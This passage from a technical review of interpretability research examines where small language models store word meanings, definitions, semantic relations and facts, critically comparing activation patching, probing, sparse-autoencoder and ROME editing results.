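That conclusion does not follow from the experiment. The factor scales $m$ after the MLP has computed it, so a vector fetched from a stored dictionary would also blend in gradually. A better test would vary the MLP's input in small steps, from the state after "err + or" to the state after "po + or", and check whether the output jumps.

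The disagreement is also narrower than it seems. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Both accounts require the model to store some information about individual words, since no general rule turns "po" and "or" into the meaning of "poor". It is still unclear whether that information is stored in a few neurons for each word or in patterns that many words share.

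The two papers also place the process at different depths, because they measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues measured when a vector becomes recognizable as the word, which happened most often around layer 15 for artificially split words. Busigin and Pinter measured when the vector contains enough information for the later layers to reach the right result, which happened by layer 2. The signal that the three main heads write in layer 1 has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the word's embedding, so a search for recognizable words would miss it.

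Busigin and Pinter could study only single-token words, because their measure compares each split version of a word with the intact word. Kaplan and colleagues still provide the best evidence for rare words, names and technical terms, which are always split into several tokens.

### Choosing between senses

After a model recognizes the word "lamb", it must still use context to determine whether the word means an animal or a meal. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this. The adjective determines the meaning in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Human raters had scored how related the two uses of the noun are in 504 such sentence pairs. At each layer, Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance between the model's two vectors for the noun, then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these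 distances explained ($R^2$, where 1 means all of it).

In Pythia-14M, the best layer was the third of six, with an $R^2$ of 0.15. In Pythia-410M, it was the last of 24, with an $R^2$ of 0.524, compared with a human level of 0.64. Pythia-12B did only slightly better than Pythia-410M. The smallest model's vectors therefore reflect word senses poorly, and any mechanism found in that model explains a weak ability.

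In the third layer of Pythia-14M, the head that Rivière and Trott label head 2 directed 76% of its attention from the noun to the adjective on average. In this head and another in the same layer that also stood out, attention to the adjective rose at about the same point in training as the model's $R^2$, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000.

But the adjective always comes right before the noun, so a head that only attends to the previous token would show the same pattern. Rivière and Trott therefore varied the sentences. In phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mainly to "of", while head 1 still attended to "friendly". When the cue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to it were mostly different ones in the last layer. Pythia-14M has no general head for choosing senses, but Pythia-410M has several heads that attended to the cue in every variation.

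A head can attend to the cue without the model using it, so Rivière and Trott also erased the heads' learned attention by setting their query and key weights to zero. In Pythia-14M, erasing the candidate heads lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than erasing the other two heads in the same layer, a difference of roughly a fifth of the intact model's score. In Pythia-410M, the extra drop averaged about 0.001 across layers, and they could not detect it in the best layer.

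Thus, the model whose heads look most specialized for word sense depends on them least. Rivière and Trott suggest that several of its 384 heads have overlapping functions, which would fit the backup behavior other researchers have found in Pythia and GPT-2. Another possibility is that the heads matter less than their attention would imply. Erasing larger groups of heads together would help distinguish these explanations.

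The most important result about location comes from nine further versions of Pythia-14M that differ only in their random starting weights. All nine improved at about the same point in training, but the head that attended most to the adjective was in the third layer in roughly half of them and in the fourth in the rest. Architecture and training data do not fully determine where a model performs this step, so a layer number from one model may describe only that training run.

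MLP neurons give a different view of the same problem. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked whether neurons respond more to a word's form or to its sense. They compared the activity of MLP neurons across pairs of sentences, using 407 ambiguous entries, mostly distinct words, from a corpus with hand-labeled senses. Let $O$ be the average similarity of the activity for a type of pair:

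$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{same word, different sense}} - O_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{O_{\text{same word, same sense}} - O_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

If a shared form adds $F$ to the similarity and a shared sense adds $S$, this ratio equals $(F - S)/(F + S)$. In GPT-2 small, it fell from 0.735 in layer 0 to 0.290 in layer 11. Form outweighed sense in every layer, accounting for about 87% of their combined effect in layer 0 and almost two thirds in layer 11. Most of the decline came in the first four layers and the last two, and the ratio rose slightly in between.

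Fewer than 1% of the neurons in each of the 12 layers distinguished sharply between two senses of a word, and the share was about the same in every layer. Information about a word's sense is thus concentrated in a small number of neurons spread across all the layers. Some of these neurons may have appeared to distinguish senses only by chance, because certain words had only five sentences per sense.

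Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced the activations of 142 such neurons with their averages, to see whether GPT-2 became worse at predicting sentences with the matching sense. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a model's predictions are worse.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity change, sense A sentences | Perplexity change, sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
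| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Respond to both senses alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is clear, but the result for sense A is not, because removing random neurons changed the same score slightly more, in the opposite direction. In a separate test, removing selective neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 percentage points from 73%, while removing neurons that respond to both senses lowered it by less than 1 point. GPT-2 therefore probably uses the selective neurons, but these results do not identify a particular layer.

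### Positive and negative words in GPT-2

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used activation patching across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small to study a coarser aspect of meaning, whether a word is positive or negative and how context changes that. Hatua measured the effects of patching with a probe that reads sentiment from the final layer, so the results show what a classifier can detect there, not what GPT-2 would predict.

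Hatua replaced a single positive word with a negative one and patched each layer in turn. Patching had the strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, where they were concentrated at the position of the changed word and varied little with the rest of the sentence. Variability averaged 0.038 in these layers, compared with 0.356 in layers 4 to 11. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect a word's polarity, largely regardless of context.

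If the patches replaced the residual stream, the design guarantees much of this result, as it did for the second name in Nanda's experiment. Such a patch would give the same early peak for any property of the word, including its spelling. The results show that polarity is available at the word itself in layers 0 to 3, but not that these layers compute it.

Hatua then tested 8,000 pairs in which context changes the sentiment, through negation, sarcasm, intensifiers or genre ("haunting" is praise for a horror movie but less so for a romantic comedy). Three predictions failed:

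- Context would have its strongest effects in the middle layers, 4 to 8. No type of context peaked in layers 4 to 7.
- Each type of context would have its own pattern of layers. According to Hatua, 13 of 15 types shared the same three most important layers, 9 to 11.
- The effects would spread over many layers. They instead grew steadily with depth, and layer 11 had 6.7 times the weight of layer 0. (Elsewhere, the paper words this prediction the opposite way, as concentration in specific layers.)

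Hatua instead found the largest share of integration in the late layers. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. The late layers' lead over the middle layers is modest, and both groups contributed more than the 33% that an even division would give.

The paper reports that seven types of context peaked in layers 0 to 2, but also that 13 of 15 types had layers 9 to 11 as their top three. Both cannot be true on the same measure. The paper also gives the number of types as both 14 and 15. Pairs such as "good" and "not good" differ in length, so their positions do not correspond one to one. Because the probe reads the final layer, patches near that layer may have large effects simply because they are close to it. The study is therefore weak evidence for a late stage of integration, and it does not support the idea that GPT-2 combines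 words with their context in one particular layer.

### What probes find

Probing studies cover many more models and properties than patching, but their evidence is correlational. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, including three sizes of GPT-2. One set of probes predicted a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another predicted its grammatical form, such as past tense. Accuracy for the base form started between 80% and 100% in English and fell with depth. Accuracy for the grammatical form stayed above about 90% at every depth.

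Li and Subramani also trained probes on random labels, one for each distinct word form. These did almost as well as the probes for base forms, so the base-form probes' high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects how easily a probe can memorize individual words. It doesn't establish that early layers hold the word's identity and later ones discard it. Probes for grammatical form beat those trained on random labels by 40 to 60 percentage points. The base-form probes' declining accuracy fits the shrinking influence of word form that Ait Hou and Hwa measured in GPT-2's neurons, but it doesn't show where a model represents what a word means.

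Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested meaning more directly by probing for 58 properties that psychologists have measured for thousands of words. They used five encoder models, which read text in both directions, with 304 to 570 million parameters, and five GPT-type models with 14 to 32 billion, so they didn't test any small GPT-type models. The probes read word frequency best in relatively early layers, and concreteness and emotional tone best in later ones. This order was similar across models. The final layer was never the best on their main measure, which is a probe's score minus the score of a probe trained on shuffled values.

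The exact depth of the peaks depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the vectors. When they gave the model each word alone, the peaks were sharper and came in later layers. When they used words in sentences, the probes kept 80% to 90% of their best performance over much of the network. Switching between the two methods shifted the results about as much as changing the model did.

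## Definitions and relations between words

Researchers may be able to read a word's concreteness or emotional tone from a model's activations even if the model cannot define the word, so finding where it stores definitions takes a task that requires them. At least four tasks could test whether a model knows a definition. The table splits the abbreviation task into two, one for each direction.

| Task | Invented prompt | Answer | What the model must supply |
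|---|---|---|---|
| Define a term | "A kitten is a young" | "cat" | The definition |
| Find the term for a definition | "The word for a young cat is" | "kitten" | The word that fits the description |
| Form an abbreviation | "The Chief Executive Officer (" | "CEO" | A rule for picking letters from the prompt |
| Expand an abbreviation | "CEO stands for chief" | "executive" | The missing words |
| Relate two words | "The opposite of hot is" | "cold" | The other word |

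How well a model links words to definitions can depend on how common the word is and which direction is tested. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that models could predict common words from their definitions and vice versa, but struggled with rare words. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested whether models edited to give a new definition for a term also accepted the link in reverse, from the definition to the term. Editing methods that installed the new definition well still scored relatively low on the reverse test. A patching result for one direction may therefore not hold for the other.

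### From a term to its definition

Activation patching normally scores a single token, which makes it awkward for studying definitions, since they run to several words and can be worded in many ways. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built from 452 concepts, with definitions that average 13 tokens. Its definition of "publisher" begins with "company", which could also begin a definition of "airline". An experiment that scored only that word would test whether the model outputs the right category for "publisher", but not the rest of the definition.

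Wang, Mao and colleagues traced the prompt "The definition of publisher is" in a larger model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They added noise to the term and restored activations from the clean run. Both attention and MLP outputs had strong effects early in the model. After that, attention mattered most in the middle layers and MLP outputs in the last few. The main analysis is weak evidence about definitions in general because it covers one concept and relies on noise, which can exaggerate peaks.

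In their larger experiment, the researchers tried to replace each concept's definition with that of another, for example redefining "military person" as someone who rides horses in races. They then asked whether a known instance still belonged to the category. A general should no longer count as a "military person" if the term now means a jockey. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL when the two concepts were related.

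| Method | Tokens of the new definition predicted | Same, with the prompt reworded | Instances that left the category (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one MLP layer | 69% | 39% | 18% |
| ROME, which rewrites one MLP layer | 86% | 50% | 23% |
| MEMIT, which rewrites several MLP layers | 51% | 35% | 3% |
| Stating the new definition in the prompt | 88% | 86% | 4% |

With the new definition in the prompt (last row), GPT-2 XL predicted 88% of the definition's tokens, which it could do by copying, but it changed its answer about the instance for only 4% of concepts. Llama-2-7B-Chat also changed only 4% of its answers. Either the models decide what belongs to a category without using the definition, or they are bad at applying a definition that contradicts what they have learned. ROME changed more answers, but it also altered 15% of GPT-2 XL's predictions for unrelated definitions, so general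 damage to the model may explain some of the 23% of answers that changed.

Even a score of 86% would not show that the edited layer holds definitions, because a change in one layer can override information stored in another. The scores can also overstate how well the model produces definitions, because they measure whether it predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. Wang, Mao and colleagues found that a model with a perfect score could still write something different when it generated the definition by itself.

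### From a definition to its term

Psychologists and linguists call the opposite task, finding the word that fits a description, the reverse dictionary. It is appealing because very different descriptions can lead to the same word. For example, one person might describe the moon as a glowing object in the night sky and another as the Earth's natural satellite (*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, 2025). *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) uses the task as a minimal test of whether a model can infer a concept from a description. The task also suits activation patching because the answer can be a single token.

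However, the prompt already contains the definition, so the model does not have to retrieve it. Patching can trace how the model combines the definition's words to arrive at the term, but it can't show where the model stores the definition.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, traced this task in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and in a Spanish version of the same model. They took definitions of up to 25 words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and kept only terms that the tokenizer encodes as one token. The prompts had the form "[definition] is often referred to as:". After fine-tuning the models on the task, they analyzed the test prompts that the models answered correctly.

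The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the definition, then restored activations from the clean run. They restored the residual stream one layer at a time, but MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers. For each of 818 English definitions, they listed the ten restorations that helped most.

| Restored component | Layers that appeared most often in the top ten | Main position |
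|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs, ten layers at a time | 17 to 19 (15%, 17% and 16%), and 0, 3 and 4 (about 12% each) | The prompt's closing words, about 70% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers at a time | 16 to 18 (22%, 20% and 19%) | The last token, about 99% |
| Residual stream, one layer | The last eight layers, over 85% in total | The prompt's closing words, about 99% |

The result for the residual stream is close to guaranteed, as with any late patch at the last position. The attention result is more informative because it suggests that heads in the middle and upper layers carry information from the definition to the end of the prompt.

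In early layers, the MLP outputs with the strongest effect were at words closely related to the answer. For "edge", defined as "the boundary of a surface", the effect was strongest at "boundary". When a definition contained no such word, the important MLP outputs were in later layers, at the end of the prompt. Aljaafari and colleagues infer that early MLP layers extract basic concepts from single words and later ones form concepts that no single word expresses. A simpler reading of the early effect is that noise had hidden the word "boundary" and restoring the MLP outputs recovered it. The effect would then show that the model relies on the word, but not that those layers contain the concept of an edge.

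To check their findings, the researchers had ChatGPT write five alternative definitions for each term. GPT-J answered about 42% of these correctly. Attention patterns were similar across wordings, but the locations of the important MLP outputs changed. The term's part of speech made little difference. The Spanish model gave similar results, though its MLP effects were spread over slightly more layers.

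Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the model builds up the concept gradually and represents it in a distributed way. The conclusion is plausible, but the windows make it hard to test. A single decisive layer would fall inside as many as ten overlapping windows, each of which could restore the answer. The ten best restorations could then cover ten neighboring layers. Which layers stand out also depends on how many restorations are counted. In the median trace for MLP outputs, 70% of the top ten were in layers 15 to 22, but about half of the top 50 were in layers 0 to 7.

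The paper presents its approach as "concept editing" and recommends intervening on early to central MLP layers, middle to upper attention layers, and the final residual stream. It reports no success rates for edits, so it remains untested whether these interventions would change a concept.

### Pooling the words of a definition

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, the same team (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tested a wider range of models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they merged the vectors for all the tokens of a word or phrase into a single vector and let the model continue with the shorter sequence. If the model had already assembled the word or phrase by that layer, merging the vectors should do little harm.

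The table shows how much accuracy fell at finding the term for a definition, among definitions that the model originally answered correctly. The researchers merged the tokens of each word, either by averaging their vectors or by keeping only the last one. These models were not fine-tuned for the task.

| Depth at which they merged tokens | GPT-2 large, average | GPT-2 large, last token | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, last token |
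|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 23.1% | 25.0% | 100.0% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 19.4% | 5.9% | 94.6% |
| 75% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 8.4% |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models do not compose meaning in any fixed layer. Merging whole phrases sharply reduced performance on two other tasks, finding a synonym and finding a more general term. They suggest that training rewards models for keeping information about individual tokens and combining it later.

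The Llama 3 results are a reason to interpret these losses cautiously. A quarter of the way through the model, the loss was 5.9% with one way of merging and 94.6% with the other. The depth at which a model composes a word can't depend on how a researcher merges vectors afterward, so much of the damage must come from the merging itself. The 94.6% loss is also hard to reconcile with Busigin and Pinter's finding that, within the first few layers of Llama 2, the last piece of a word carries most of what the model needs. Late merging is bound to do little harm, because few layers remain to read the merged vectors. The small losses in GPT-2 large suggest that its layers tolerate averaging well, but they don't show where the model works out which term a definition describes.

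### Forming an acronym

The evidence on how models form abbreviations is much clearer. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which GPT-2 small should continue with "WVZ". They chose the three-word names at random so that the model could not have memorized the acronyms, and they used words that the tokenizer splits after the capital letter. Across 800 prompts, the correct letter's logit was on average 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital letter, which makes the correct letter about nine times as probable.

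The researchers copied activations from a corrupted run into the clean one and looked for damage. For the third letter of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", they used three corruptions, each of which traces a different source of information:

- Changing the current word, so that "Lender" became "Tandem". The information needed for the next letter stayed at the word's capital letter until about layer 8, when it began to move to the last position. Four heads mattered most, one each in layers 8, 9, 10 and 11.
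- Changing the previous words, so that "Cane Knee" became "Ego Icy". This did less damage, and the effects were spread over more heads. Three heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 move information from each capital letter to the next, and three heads in layers 5, 8 and 10 then carry it to the end of the prompt.
- Changing the letters already written, so that "CK" became "BJ". This did more damage than changing the previous words. The model apparently uses the letters written so far to find its place in the name, and the previous words give it the same information by a longer route.

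The circuit has eight heads in total, because two of the heads that move the letter also help track the previous words. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other 136 heads with their averages, the logit difference stayed the same or rose slightly. For the third letter, restoring only the head in layer 8 while all other heads remained averaged raised the logit difference from about −1 to 2.

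The researchers also found the copying rule in the weights. When one of the four main heads attends to a capital letter that starts a word, its matrices favor the same letter without the preceding space, which is the token the acronym needs. The pattern is faint in a single head but clear when the four are added together. To find the first letter, the heads seem to derive a word's position partly from how strongly the word attends to the start of the text, which tends to fall with distance. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third words made almost no difference, but swapping these attention values shifted the heads' attention between the two words.

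Eight heads are sufficient for this behavior. The experiment did not test whether removing only those eight would destroy it, so another set of heads might also be able to do the task. Patching single MLP layers had little effect, but as in the two-name task, this does not show that the model can do without them.

The circuit contains no information about what any acronym means. The phrase "Wreck Vibe Zipper" is meaningless, but the prompt contains all the letters needed for its acronym, and the researchers got the same results with made-up words. Expanding an acronym requires information that the prompt lacks. No rule turns "CEO" into "chief executive officer", and the same letters may stand for different phrases in different fields. Even a model that can expand the acronym may lack information about what a chief executive does.

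This distinction matters for the 2025 epilepsy study, whose definition question was about "IEDs" (interictal epileptiform discharges). A model could answer by recalling those three words, without any information about what the discharges are. The acronym circuit doesn't support the claim that definitions are local, because it goes from the full words to the abbreviation and needs no definition.

A patching experiment on expanding abbreviations could compare "CEO stands for chief", which should be followed by "executive", with "CFO stands for chief", which should be followed by "financial". But the middle letter of each abbreviation is also the first letter of the answer, so the researchers would have to separate recall of the phrase from a preference for words that start with E or F.

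### Synonyms, opposites and kinds

A definition often relates a word to other words. A beagle is a kind of dog, so "dog" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "beagle", and "beagle" is a hyponym (a more specific term) of "dog". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tests for these two relations, as well as synonyms and opposites, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

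They took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and placed them in neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They then trained a probe at each layer to classify the relation. With five equally frequent options, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
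|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 65% (68%) | 68% (73%) | 91% (98%) |
| More specific term | 55% (58%) | 59% (64%) | 80% (84%) |
| More general term | 50% (54%) | 52% (56%) | 66% (75%) |
| Synonym | 46% (49%) | 50% (54%) | 72% (74%) |

Opposites were easiest in all three models, and synonyms were hardest in the two small ones. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports poor results for synonyms and better ones for general and specific terms, after excluding pairs of synonyms that share a base form. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" occur in similar contexts, just as synonyms do, so context is a poor guide to the difference between the two relations.

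In the two small models, the best layer beat the average by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so no layer stands out. Diera and Scherp also report that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers, based partly on a center of mass. If $a_l$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $l$ in a model with $L$ layers, this is

$$\text{center of mass} = \frac{0 \cdot a_0 + 1 \cdot a_1 + \dots + (L-1) \cdot a_{L-1}}{a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_{L-1}}$$

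When accuracy is the same at every layer, the formula gives $(L-1)/2$, the middle of the model. A signal spread evenly over all layers would therefore also produce a central value. Because the accuracies are nearly flat, the central value is weak evidence for a peak in the middle.

The researchers next tested whether the probes could identify which word in a pair was more general. They reversed the order of each pair and switched its label between "more general" and "more specific" to match. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should perform equally well on both versions.

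| Original label | Pythia-70M, original → reversed | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general term | 69% → 60% | 71% → 63% | 88% → 81% |
| More specific term | 67% → 43% | 74% → 45% | 89% → 65% |

Reversal did about three times as much harm to pairs labeled "more specific" as to pairs labeled "more general". Diera and Scherp infer that models favor one direction of the hierarchy. The probe could cause part of the effect. After reversal, the right answer for the "more specific" pairs is "more general", and a probe biased toward "more specific" in uncertain cases would get many of them wrong. It is also unclear which direction the models favor, because the paper's examples are inconsistent about the word order of a hypernym pair ("dog" comes before "animal" in one place and after it in another).

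Diera and Scherp looked for causes using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. For each relation, they chose the 256 or 296 features to which a probe gave the most weight. They then tested whether adding these features to unrelated word pairs made the probe detect the relation, and whether removing them from related pairs stopped it from doing so.

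| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of unrelated pairs switched to the relation | 16–25% | 2–9% | 66–79% |
| Share of related pairs that lost it | 14–21% | 4–14% | 24–62% |

In Llama 3.1, adding the features for "more general term" worked well, but removing them lowered the probe's margin by only 0.18 standard units, compared with 0.94 for "more specific term". Diera and Scherp suggest that the model stores the first relation redundantly across many features and the second in a compact set. However, the two relations differed less in how often the probe's decision changed. After the features were removed, the probe no longer detected the relation in 35% of "more general term" cases and 41% of "more specific term" cases. This small difference is limited evidence for two kinds of storage.

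These interventions measure the probe's output, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the words the model would predict. The test is also somewhat circular, because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so changing the features with the largest weights is likely to change the score. Changing randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect, but for the same reason this control was easy to pass.

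The weak results in the small models are more interesting because the test favored large effects and still found only small ones in GPT-2. GPT-2's information about these relations may be spread over many more than 296 features, or the autoencoder may represent it poorly. The probe was also less accurate on GPT-2 to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### General and specific concepts

If models stored a hierarchy of concepts in order, "dog" and "animal" might be at different depths. *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) used patching to look for such an order in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The study used the language model Grok-3 to arrange WordNet nouns for animals, food and trees into hierarchies, which gave 241 concepts and 892 pairs of prompts.

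In one pair, the first prompt is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" and the second is "The color of a cherry is". The researchers copied the residual stream at "turmeric" into the position of "cherry", one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the logit for "yellow". From the five layers $l_i$ with the largest effects $\Delta_i$, they calculated an average depth:

$$\text{depth} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, l_i \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\Delta_j}}$$

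Each concept's depth is the average over the nouns under it. The table compares each general concept with the specific ones directly below it and shows how often the specific concept had the smaller depth. If depth were unrelated to generality, the figure would be about 50%.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
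| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |

Specific concepts usually came first, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 18 cases by one statistical test and in 14 by the other. But the order reversed for trees in Llama-2-7B and was absent for animals in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the smallest model. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends on the model and the category. They suggest that trees form a flatter hierarchy than animals or food, and they found a weak link with word frequency.

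Patching single attention heads gave no consistent order. For trees in Mistral-7B, the specific concept never came first. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts are spread across heads, so one head may have too little effect to measure. The results could also mean that attention heads have no such order.

The depth measured in this experiment depends heavily on when the model reads a property from the noun, so it is not necessarily where the model stores the concept. An early patch does little more than swap the two nouns, so it can work even if the model has retrieved nothing yet. A late patch fails once the model has moved the information it needs from the noun to later positions in the prompt. Different concepts were also tested with questions about different properties, which the model may read at different depths. The turmeric prompt contains the word "yellow", so the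 copied vector may carry the answer from the prompt rather than from the model's knowledge of spices.

The percentages also don't measure how many layers apart the concepts are. A specific concept that comes a tenth of a layer earlier than a general one counts as much as one that comes ten layers earlier. The results are reasonable evidence that generality has some relation to processing depth in these models, but they don't show that the models process specific concepts in one layer and general ones in a later layer.

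### Whether definitions are local

Of these tasks, only forming acronyms has a clearly local mechanism, and it involves no meaning. For tasks that require meaning, the results lean toward distributed processing, but they come mostly from methods that use ten-layer windows, which would make even a local computation look spread out, or that measure a probe instead of the model's answer. The evidence for small models is especially thin. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, probes detect relations between words almost equally well at every layer, and the interventions had weak effects.

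These studies neither support nor refute a general claim that definitions are local. A model might retrieve a term's definition in one or two layers but need many layers to get from a definition to its term, because it must first combine the definition's words. The edits in GPT-2 XL also suggest that a model can produce a new definition of a term without changing which things it classifies as examples. "Definitional knowledge" may therefore cover several abilities located in different parts of the model.

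Researchers could test whether the same MLP layers matter when a model goes from "kitten" to "cat" as when it goes from "cat" to "kitten". The prompts "A kitten is a young" and "A puppy is a young" call for "cat" and "dog", while "The word for a young cat is" and "The word for a young dog is" call for "kitten" and "puppy". The prompts in each pair differ by one word. If the model can complete all four correctly, patching each MLP layer's output separately would show which layers matter in each direction. If the layers differ, the question of where the model stores the definition of "kitten" has no single answer.

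## Stored facts, and whether locating them helps to edit them

"A kitten is a young cat" and "The Space Needle is in Seattle" both link a subject to an answer through a relation, and a model that completes either sentence must supply the answer from its weights. Researchers have studied facts about places, people and companies much more closely than definitions, often in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They have also asked whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it.

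### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

The best-known attempt to locate facts is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), though later work has revised much of it. The researchers collected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject (here "The Space Needle") lowered this by 18.6 percentage points on average. The researchers then restored activations from the clean run to see how much of the lost probability they could recover.

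| Restored activations | Position | Probability regained | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Subject's last token | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Subject's last token | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Subject's last token | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Prompt's last token | 8.0 points | 43% |

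The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the strong effect at the subject's last token, which came mainly from MLP layers.

Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. The middle MLP layers therefore change the subject's vector in a way that the answer depends on. This is better evidence about those layers than the peak in the residual stream is.

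Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts when the model processes the subject's last token. The outputs of these layers add up, and attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

This account is less local than the peak might suggest. Restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time. They also used noise, which produces a much sharper peak in this model than replacing words does. Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

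### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this account and called it Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The method treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. In GPT-2 XL, a key is the list of 6,400 neuron values that the layer computes at the subject's last token, and a value is the vector of 1,600 numbers that the layer adds to the stream. If we write both as columns, the memory is $v = Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher takes three steps:

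1. Find the key. Run the model on the subject after various short random texts, and average the neuron values at the subject's last token. The result is $k_*$.
2. Find the new value. Search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model does not lose track of what the subject is.
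3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how neuron values vary together in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by

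$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 when $k$ equals $k_*$, so the edited subject gets exactly the new value. For an unrelated subject, it should be close to 0. "Rank-one" means the added matrix is the product of one column and one row. Such a matrix can still change all of the roughly 10 million weights in $W$, so the edit is confined to one layer but not to a few weights within it.

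ROME worked well by the standards of 2022. On a set of 10,000 question-and-answer records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer to 88.1% of reworded questions, compared with 21.3% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several wordings but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the subject's last token and around the 18th layer, close to the peak found by tracing. They took this match as confirmation that the MLP layers there store the facts.

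### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The match held on average across many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether it also holds for individual facts. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak one.

They tested this mainly in a larger model, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They chose 652 facts that it completed correctly and traced each one by adding noise and restoring MLP outputs, five layers at a time. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and scored the edits by

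$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. The score is 1 if the edit makes that answer certain and 0 if it changes nothing.

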